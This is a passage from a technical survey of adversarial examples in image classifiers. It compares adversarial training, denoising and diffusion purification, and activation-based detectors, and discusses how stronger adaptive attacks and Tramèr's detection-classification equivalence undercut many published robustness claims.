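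The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a model discard features it would otherwise keep, even when it has room for them. But a weak feature isn't quite what Ilyas and colleagues meant by non-robust, since a reconstruction task has no labels for a feature to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation and that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two strengths. A harder test would spread the strengths evenly from 0.2 to 6.0 and vary the size of the attack. If the explanation is right, the cut-off between kept and dropped features should rise as the attack gets larger.

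His other experiment used features of equal strength. The adversarially trained model again dropped more features than the normal one at all four levels of sparsity, though he chose these levels because the effect appears there consistently. Differences in strength can't explain this result, but it doesn't support his explanation either, since no feature in that data is less robust than any other. The model may be reducing interference by representing fewer features, as Gorton and Lewis would predict.

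Elimadi reports that the dropped features also had more harmful interference than the ones the model kept. This evidence is weak because he counts a feature as dropped when its weights are close to zero, then rescales the weights to compare directions, and the direction of such small weights may be little more than noise.

### How to decide between the explanations

The toy experiments support the claim that adversarial training can make a model represent fewer features, and that the features lost are those an attack can easily erase. For real classifiers, the evidence is a reconstruction error with two possible explanations and a feature count that rises in some networks and falls in others. These two results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis studied networks trained to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than distinguishing the ten in CIFAR-10. By Bereska and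 colleagues' account, such networks would be short of capacity and should lose features under adversarial training.

To test whether adversarial training changes a network's features, a researcher could train pairs of ResNet-18 networks at several widths, with one network in each pair trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. The researcher would then fit a single sparse autoencoder to each pair's activations on the same pictures. Bereska and colleagues suggest a joint autoencoder of this kind. Because the two networks would share a dictionary, the researcher could see which features appear in both and which in only one, and could then measure how far an attack within the limit can change each feature and how much the features' directions overlap.

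If Elimadi is right, the features missing from the adversarially trained network will be the ones that attacks change most. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the remaining directions will overlap less. If Bereska and colleagues are right, narrow networks will lose features and wide ones will gain them. The shared dictionary would also show whether the added features are new or more robust versions of old ones. Two ordinary networks with different random starting weights would again provide the baseline.

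Even a clear result would not settle whether superposition causes vulnerability, since adversarial training could reduce superposition as a side effect. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through the network's architecture and then measuring robustness. If such a network, trained only on clean images, withstood adaptive attacks better than an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy, the result would be good evidence that overlapping features make image classifiers vulnerable.

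## What happens to activations when the input or a hidden layer is cleaned?

Activations are easier to compare when a defence cleans the picture or a hidden layer than when it retrains the network. The classifier's weights don't change, so a researcher can compare each neuron's activation before and after cleaning. The target for the cleaned activations is what the same layer produces on the original picture, before the attack.

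A recovery ratio measures how close the cleaning comes to that target. Let x be a clean picture, x′ its attacked version, c the cleaning step and fₗ(x) the activations of layer l. Then

Rₗ = ‖fₗ(c(x′)) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖

The ratio is 0 if cleaning restores the clean activations exactly, 1 if it leaves the activations as far from the clean ones as they were before, and more than 1 if it moves them farther away. The same formula works for pixels, treated as layer zero.

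Suppose the last layer has one neuron for each of two classes, and the picture belongs to the first class.

| | Activations | Distance from clean | Recovery ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (2, 0) | 0 | – | Right |
| Attacked picture | (0, 2) | 2.83 | – | Wrong |
| After cleaning method 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.25 | Right |
| After cleaning method 2 | (0.9, 1.1) | 1.56 | 0.55 | Wrong |
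| After cleaning method 3 | (5, 0) | 3.00 | 1.06 | Right |

Method 2 removes nearly half of the disturbance but doesn't correct the label, while Method 3 corrects the label but leaves the activations farther from the clean ones than the attack did. So the ratio measures how much a defence restores activations, but that is not enough to tell whether the defence works.

### Small leftovers grow through the layers

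Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this disturbance layer by layer in a frozen Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. They divided each distance by the size of the clean activations. The recovery ratio is their value for cleaned pictures divided by their value for attacked ones.

The first two denoisers tested learn to match the clean picture pixel by pixel. One is an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer. The other is a U-net, which has extra links that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. The table gives the results of both for attacks on Inception v3, with ratios calculated from the average pixel distances.

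| Limit and defence | Pixel distance from clean | Pixel recovery ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, none | 0.0177 | – | 14.5% |
| 4/255, autoencoder | 0.0359 | 2.03 | 51.4% |
| 4/255, U-net | 0.0140 | 0.79 | 20.0% |
| 16/255, none | 0.0437 | – | 14.4% |
| 16/255, autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.82 | 36.7% |
| 16/255, U-net | 0.0164 | 0.38 | 13.8% |

At the larger limit, the U-net removed about 62% of the pixel disturbance, but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy more than tripled with the autoencoder at the smaller limit, even though the autoencoder doubled the disturbance.

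The low accuracy on attacked pictures after cleaning comes from the direction of the leftover perturbation rather than its size. The U-net changed clean pictures by an average of 0.0150, and the classifier still got 75.3% of them right. On attacked pictures the leftover was only slightly larger, at 0.0164, yet accuracy was 13.8%. The part of a perturbation that survives cleaning can still push many neurons the same way, whereas the effects of most other changes partly cancel.

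Liao and colleagues followed 30 attacked pictures through the network. After the U-net cleaned them, the remaining disturbance was small at the pixels but grew with each stage, and by the top layer it was close to that of the uncleaned attack. The recovery ratio rose towards 1 because the layers amplified the remaining disturbance by a larger factor than the uncleaned one. This was probably because the full perturbation was more than the attack needed and its effect levelled off.

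The solution was to keep the U-net but change its training loss to the distance between the classifier's late activations on the cleaned picture and on the original, unattacked picture. When the loss compared class scores, accuracy was 76.2% on clean pictures, 75.2% on pictures attacked at 4/255 and 69.2% on those attacked at 16/255. A related version won a 2017 defence competition with 107 teams.

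The guided denoiser showed the opposite pattern. Its pictures were noisier than the attacked ones, so the ratio was above 1 at the pixels, but at the last layer the disturbance was close to that of random noise. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful one. The added change was not specific to Inception v3. With the same denoiser in front of a ResNet, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%.

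A low ratio at the last layer is weak evidence here, however, since the denoiser's training directly rewarded it.

### Cleaning hidden layers

If disturbances grow inside the network, it makes sense to remove them there. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, looked at feature maps, each of which shows one channel's activations as a picture. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, a map from the middle of a ResNet-50 was active mainly on meaningful parts of the scene. For the attacked version, which the network labelled "space heater", the map was also active in irrelevant areas.

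They inserted blocks that smooth these maps. The best version replaces the activations at each place with a weighted average over all places, giving more weight to places with similar activations:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

A 1×1 convolution then adjusts the result, and the block adds it to the original activations. These steps let the network learn how much smoothing to use, which matters because smoothing can also remove useful signals.

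Unlike Liao and colleagues, Xie and colleagues trained their denoising blocks together with the rest of the network, using adversarial training. The weights therefore differ from those of the original network, so a recovery ratio between the two would mean little. Xie and colleagues report that feature noise was hard to compare between models because adding a block tends to change the scale of every feature. Their before-and-after maps show the input and output of the smoothing operation within one network. That comparison is fair, but the maps are selected examples and not a measurement.

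| Adversarially trained ResNet-152, ImageNet | Clean pictures | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The attacks had a limit of 16/255 and used gradients that passed through the blocks, so the gain of about three points is better evidence than the same gain in a test that ignores the defence. The attacks also aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Most of the robustness evidently came from adversarial training. Blocks without the smoothing operation did worse than blocks with it, so the extra weights don't explain the whole gain. Smoothing alone wasn't enough either, since removing the 1×1 convolution reduced accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%.

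### What cleaning removes, and what it costs

JPEG compression removes fine detail by splitting a picture into coarse and fine patterns and rounding their strengths, which erases many of the faint ones. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With eight levels on the 0 to 255 scale, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart, and one rounding boundary is at 91. If an attacker lowers a value from 100 to 92, both round to 109, so the change disappears. If the attacker lowers a value from 95 to 87, the rounded value drops from 109 to 73, so a change of 8 becomes one of 36. When values are spread evenly, a change of 8 moves about 22% of them across a boundary, and the average shift after rounding is still 8. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer values without reducing its average size. Coarser rounding doesn't change that average, but it destroys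 more of the picture.

An autoencoder also loses fine detail, which in Liao and colleagues' tests cut accuracy on clean inputs from 76.7% to 58.3%, a drop similar to the one caused by the autoencoder in front of the medical classifier. The U-net's extra links prevented most of the loss, but the perturbation could pass through them too.

Diffusion-based purification uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked picture x′ with random noise n,

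x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. A setting t\* controls how much noise goes in. At t\* = 0.1, their choice for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attack at 8/255 changes a pixel by at most 0.06.

The noise alone may not be enough to mask the perturbation, despite its apparent size, because random changes mostly cancel when a neuron sums its inputs. For the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights of ±0.1, the perturbation can shift the sum by about 6, while the noise typically shifts it by about 1. The denoising steps therefore have to remove much of what remains.

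Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.0% at t\* = 0.075 and 89.0% at 0.1, compared with about 95% for an undefended network of the same kind. In another test, reported in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), DiffPure's clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 61.7% as t\* rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while its robust accuracy rose from 40.6% to 48.2% and then dropped to 41.7%.

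### Does purification restore the clean picture?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved pictures further from the clean ones, although Nie and colleagues had thought that their purified pictures matched them. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance to the clean picture from 1.077 to 3.641, a pixel recovery ratio of 3.4. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distance in a semantic space, where pictures with similar content lie close together, did not explain robustness either.

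Much of that distance comes from the purifier's randomness. Liu and Wei found that changing the random noise affected the output about 170 times as much as changing the picture within the attacker's range. When they fixed the noise, purification pulled pictures together, shrinking a cluster of slightly altered copies from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241.

For a random purifier, then, the recovery ratio defined above mostly measures the noise. A researcher who wants to know what happens to the perturbation should purify the clean and attacked pictures with the same noise and compare those two:

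Sₗ = ‖fₗ(c(x′)) − fₗ(c(x))‖ / ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖

Liu and Wei's radii suggest a value of roughly 0.24 at the pixels, but the radii are averages over sampled pictures, and an attacker will look for the direction that shrinks least. Liu and Wei also found that diffusion models that compress the pictures more give a larger genuine gain in robustness.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) used maps of how purifiers respond to small changes and similarly found that purification seldom reversed a perturbation and more often smoothed or redirected it.

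### Old adversarial examples and new ones

Liao and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy against attacks designed against the classifier without the denoiser, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. At the same limit of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier give any wrong label they chose.

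The denoiser had no randomness and no steps that block gradients, so ordinary PGD was enough to attack it. The earlier result therefore came from testing without adversarial examples made against the defended model, not from gradient masking.

When the recovery ratio is computed on adversarial examples made without considering the cleaning, it measures only how the cleaning handles such examples. It doesn't limit how poorly the cleaning can do against the worst perturbation. In Athalye and Carlini's test, the network gave the wrong label every time, so its last-layer activations can't have been close to the clean ones, even though the same denoiser had restored them well on examples made without considering it.

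New examples can also make the ratio misleading. An old example might disturb a layer by 1.0 before cleaning and 0.1 after, a ratio of 0.1, while a new example might disturb it by 0.4 before and 1.2 after, a ratio of 3. The undefended classifier might label the new example correctly, because the attacker designed the perturbation to take effect only after cleaning. A study of new examples should therefore report the distance after cleaning as well as the ratio.

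### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

Making new adversarial examples is not enough to test a defence if the attack can't get useful gradients. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, random cleaning gives a different gradient on each run, and a long chain of steps can make gradients vanish or explode. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes these as three forms of gradient masking. Seven of the nine defences it examined, all from one 2018 conference, relied on masking. Better attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

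Several of these were cleaning defences. One group included JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and rebuilding pictures from clean patches. The strongest defence in that group fell from over 60% accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards a more probable one, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy to 9%. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

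According to the paper, the gradients an attack uses are probably misleading if a single-step attack does better than one with many small steps, if an attacker who doesn't know the weights does better than one who does, or if an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input ever fails.

Comparing activations does not reveal whether an attack failed because it followed a useless gradient. The images from such an attack will barely change the activations in the late layers, so the defended model will look as stable as it would if no adversarial examples existed.

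### Diffusion purification since 2022

DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen with each better test. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64%, using a numerical solver to estimate gradients because calculating them exactly needs too much memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the purification process. *ADBM* (2024) criticised later tests for using incomplete gradients, or too few steps and too few random samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also gave the attacker the random noise.

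| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, with known noise | 16.8% |

The tests differ in other details, but Lee and Kim isolated the effect of the gradients. Under the same type of attack, the figure was 74.38% with the solver's gradients and 46.84% with direct gradients. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, direct gradients lowered the figure from 75.59% to 24.06%.

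A real attacker can't know the noise in advance, so the 16.8% is better read as an estimate of how much the cleaning itself achieves. On that reading, roughly 30 of the 46 points come from the attacker not knowing the noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mostly evade attacks and can't remove perturbations. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because the undefended network would score close to zero and Liu and Wei found that compression has a real effect.

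Randomness also protects less if an attacker can try again. Suppose an attacked picture fools the classifier on 20% of random draws. One attempt usually fails, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, therefore argue that testing each picture once understates the risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the same criticism. They also argue that attacks mainly steer the diffusion model, so that the purified picture itself resembles an adversarial one. *DiffBreak* proposes a majority vote over several purified copies. The attack in the example would rarely win such a vote, so judging a voting defence by its worst draw would overstate the risk.

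More recent results haven't restored the original claims. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier, though the attack started from only 64 pictures. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under an attack from *DiffBreak* that changes broad areas of the picture. That attack is limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual per-pixel limit, so the figure doesn't belong in the table above. The purifier that *TARO* proposes did much better in its designers' own tests.

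Simple cleaning has done no better in a newer setting, shop web pages shown to AI agents. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that when the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

High figures for diffusion purifiers still appear, often because of a weaker test that approximates the gradient by treating the cleaning as if it left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* finds this reasonable for JPEG, which changes pictures little, but not for diffusion models. Under that test, the 2025 frequency-domain paper lists DiffPure at 81.45% and its own method at 89.07%. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the same approximation for speech recordings because exact gradients require too much computation. This is a real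 obstacle, as the successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

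## What do detectors read in activations, and how well does it hold up?

Retraining and cleaning are both meant to give an attacked picture its correct label, while a detector only has to flag the picture as suspect. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so it needs a signal that already separates clean from adversarial inputs in the original network.

Two rates describe how well a signal works. The detection rate is the share of attacked pictures the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean pictures it flags. Lowering the threshold for suspicion raises both. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a random attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

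### The signals

The most direct approach is to train a second network to detect attacks from the first network's activations. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, froze it, and made an adversarial version of every training picture. They then trained a small network to tell clean pictures from attacked ones using the activations of one hidden layer. A detector trained on one attack also worked on similar and weaker attacks. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similarly trained detector that missed a different type of attack and did poorly on perturbations smaller than those it was trained on. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a detector on every intermediate layer and combines their outputs. Its average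 detection accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

Other detectors use a statistic that their designers chose in advance. One option, which Lee, Lee and colleagues used in a 2018 detector, is the distance between a picture's activations and the average activations of a class:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here a is the picture's activations, μ is the class average on clean training pictures, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A shift of 2 in the first neuron gives a distance of 1, while a shift of 0.5 in the second gives a distance of 5. The distance is therefore sensitive to shifts in low-variance directions, which barely affect CKA.

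Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how a picture's neighbours are spread out. On a flat sheet of evenly spaced points, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. In a ten-dimensional cloud it takes in 1,024 times as many. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates the number of dimensions from this growth. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, with r_k the largest, then

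LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 8.5, because the neighbours are all at similar distances.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. Clean pictures are thought to lie close to surfaces with relatively few dimensions, but an attacker can change every pixel and so push a picture off its surface, to where its neighbours come from several surfaces. The LID of their adversarial examples was much higher than that of clean pictures, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They then trained a detector on the LID values from different layers. Its training set included pictures with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation, labelled as harmless, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging every altered picture.

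They offered this as a proof of concept and used the attacks with default settings. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was ineffective when the adversarial examples came from another network.

Detectors can also use how a picture's activations change from layer to layer. An attacked picture of a dog should resemble other dogs in the early layers and, say, cats in the last ones. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, gave each picture a provisional label at every layer, based on the five clean pictures with the closest activations. They also measured how often clean pictures change label from one layer to the next, and found that this is common early in the network and rare near the end.

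Suppose the chance that the label switches is 0.5 after the first layer, 0.2 after the second and 0.01 after the third. A picture with the labels cat, dog, dog, dog has a log-likelihood of ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.99 = −0.93. A picture with the labels dog, dog, dog, cat has a log-likelihood of ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.01 = −5.52, so the detector would score the second picture as more suspicious.

The AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 6.3% of clean pictures overall, but 30–40% of the clean pictures that the detector wrongly flagged. A late change of label is evidently a sign that a picture is hard to classify, whether or not anyone has altered it. When Katzir and Elovici left out the misclassified pictures, the AUC rose to 0.95, but a detector in use can't do this because nobody knows yet which pictures are misclassified.

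CKA between layers has been the weakest signal. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) computed a vision transformer's CKA heatmap on clean ImageNet pictures, then measured how far the heatmaps of small batches departed from it. They compared the distributions of these departures for clean and attacked batches using an overlap coefficient, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives the overlap at the most reactive layer of one transformer.

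| Attack | Classifier's accuracy | Overlap with clean batches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | – |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| FGSM, limit 0.062 | 10.6% | 0.93 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM with a much smaller perturbation, yet it barely changed CKA. The change in CKA depended on the size of the perturbation, not on whether the attack worked. CKA also can't be used to judge a single picture. Lemarchant and colleagues used batches of four, which may have been too small to show a modest effect, because similarity is high by chance when a layer has many more neurons than there are pictures.

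### Stronger attacks and informed attackers

Most of these figures come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew different amounts about the detector. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker used a stronger attack without knowing a detector was present. An attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten. Five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

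Four of the ten detectors use activations or the network's behaviour when some neurons are switched off. The results are for CIFAR-10 unless the table lists another dataset.

| Signal | Detection of weaker attacks | Stronger attack, attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on hidden activations (Metzen and colleagues) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | Evades it with a perturbation 34% larger |
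| Main directions of variation in hidden layers | 80%, with no false alarms (ImageNet) | 56%, with 40% false alarms | – |
| Density of training pictures nearby in the last hidden layer | – | Fails, as 80% of attacked pictures look more normal than the originals | Evades it on MNIST with a perturbation 86% larger |
| Disagreement between predictions when random neurons are switched off | 96%, with under 1% false alarms (MNIST) | 95% | Evades it with a perturbation about five times larger |

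The detector catches 81% of adversarial pictures, but it raises so many false alarms that its flags are hard to act on. If 10 pictures in 1,000 are adversarial, it will catch about 8 of them and also flag 277 clean ones.

Carlini and Wagner found why one detector, which used pixels instead of activations, worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. It relied on adversarial examples having unusual values in the components of the picture that vary least. In MNIST, those components are mostly border pixels, which are almost always black, and common attacks had made them slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame.

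The signals in activations have a similar weakness. The definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the input change and requires a wrong label, but it places no condition on hidden activations. Only the class scores have to change so that they favour another class, and real members of that class produce such scores too. A high LID or a late change of label is therefore a feature of the attacks that researchers tried. Other adversarial examples may lack these features, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to look for such examples.

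The detector that switches off random neurons was a partial exception. It looked fairly robust against Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time. It used larger perturbations, which were still invisible on CIFAR-10 but approached what people can notice on MNIST.

Later designers knew about these results, and some tested their detectors against informed attackers. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) re-examined four detectors that nobody had yet broken, two of which read activations. The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond strongly to planted patterns, in the hope that attacks will drift towards them, and then flags any picture whose activations resemble those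 a planted pattern produces. Unlike most detectors, it alters the classifier. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's dense-layer activations, much as Metzen and colleagues did with convolutional layers.

In the table, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label and the detector doesn't flag the picture. The retests set each detector to flag 5% of clean pictures.

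| Detector | Success in the original tests | Retest, limit 0.01 | Retest, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of the label to changes in the decision boundary | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The designers of both activation-based detectors confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded detection. Even when the detectors flagged half of all clean pictures, attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 still succeeded 92% of the time against the honeypot and 86.5% of the time against dense-layer analysis.

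These results cast doubt on detectors that have not faced such a test, including Katzir and Elovici's and the one from the follow-up to the medical study, which also learned from dense-layer activations. Katzir and Elovici chose nearest-neighbour labels partly because these give an attacker no gradient to follow, but this is gradient masking.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Fourteen broken detectors don't prove that the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. Tramèr counts a detector as robust on a picture at distance ε if it accepts the clean picture with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting a clean picture counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

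He then proves that anyone with such a detector could, in principle, build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share of pictures. The classifier runs the detector and returns the detector's label if it accepts the input. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

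To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean picture x by at most ε/2 to x′. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. Within that distance, every input that the detector accepts has the right label.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within ε/2 of it. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equivalent, up to that factor of two and ignoring computing time.

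The result can be used to check claims about a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector's designers report 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejections of attacked pictures as successes. This implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best classifier that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Either the designers have made a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack they tested against was too weak.

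He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added them up to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. For instance, one CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 100 − 44 = 56%. The best classifier reached 10% at half the distance.

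Lee, Lee and colleagues' claims for their detector implied that a classifier could reach at least 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255, when the best classifier at the time reached 59%. Classifiers have improved since, but the claim still looks too high. The top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count reaches 75.28% at 8/255, and no model can be more accurate at a larger limit than at a smaller one.

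Nobody could run the classifier in the proof, because searching every input within ε/2 is not feasible for a deep network. If unlimited computing at test time made robust classification much easier, a strong detector would imply nothing surprising, which would weaken the argument. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the evidence he cites suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than computing does. He acknowledges that the question is open.

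Tramèr's comparison is also harsh on some of the papers, because it treats their results as claims about the worst case when many designers had tested only fixed attacks. The LID detector's results implied a robust accuracy of at least 99% on MNIST, compared with 72% for the best classifier, but Ma and colleagues had explicitly left robust detection to future work. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover stickers or patches, whose size researchers usually measure by area.

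Detection can still bring a benefit even if it is nearly as hard as robust classification. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so a weak attack can't have inflated their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier that Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255. A detector had 37% at 8/255, so the option to reject an input allowed almost the same guarantee against perturbations twice as large.

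### What a detector can still do

A detector can make attacks harder even if it can't stop them. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed a perturbation five times larger to evade a detector that randomly switches neurons off than to fool the network without it. Carlini and Wagner found that evading this detector was almost as hard as fooling a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know, and they considered randomness the most promising direction for further research.

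The evidence for detectors is also stronger when the attacker knows less. Metzen and colleagues point out that a system has to show its users the classifier's label but can hide the detector's output. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a detector that learns how hidden neurons usually respond to natural pictures, without examples of attacks. According to the survey, it did well against attackers with no or partial knowledge of the system. Those results don't extend to attackers with full knowledge.

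Keeping a detector secret gives limited protection, however. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the detector from Metzen and colleagues on different halves of the data. On MNIST, adversarial examples that evaded one copy also evaded the other 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbation was 28% larger. An attacker who knows the design and has similar data may therefore not need access to the detector itself.

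Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous system could respond to an alarm by handing control to a person. This is practical only if false alarms are rare, which is why Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 1,000 pictures are adversarial, even a 1% rate would produce about 10 false alarms, as many as there are attacks.

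## Can networks have similar activations and behave differently?

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Across a set of pictures, neuron A takes the values 10 and −10, and neuron B takes the values 1 and −1. B is positive for cats and negative for dogs, and A varies independently of B, so only B distinguishes the classes. If we delete B, the CKA between the old and new layers is 0.99995, but the classifier now does no better than chance.

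| Change to the layer | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B deleted | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 50% |
| A deleted | 0.01 | 1.80 | 100% |

Deleting A has the opposite effect. The layer now looks almost unrelated to the original, but the classifier still gets every picture right. A's values are ten times as large as B's, so its variance is 100 times as large. The Procrustes distance therefore counts A 100 times as much as B, and CKA, which squares the variances, counts it 10,000 times as much. Neither measure reflects how much the two neurons matter to the classifier, because the next layer can make up for B's small values with a large weight.

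Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing networks, call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

### What similarity scores miss

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* reports something close to the worked case in BERT, a language model. The researchers deleted principal components from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the directions along which the activations vary least. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

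| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA showed anything unusual. Weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure, but it was too sensitive. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

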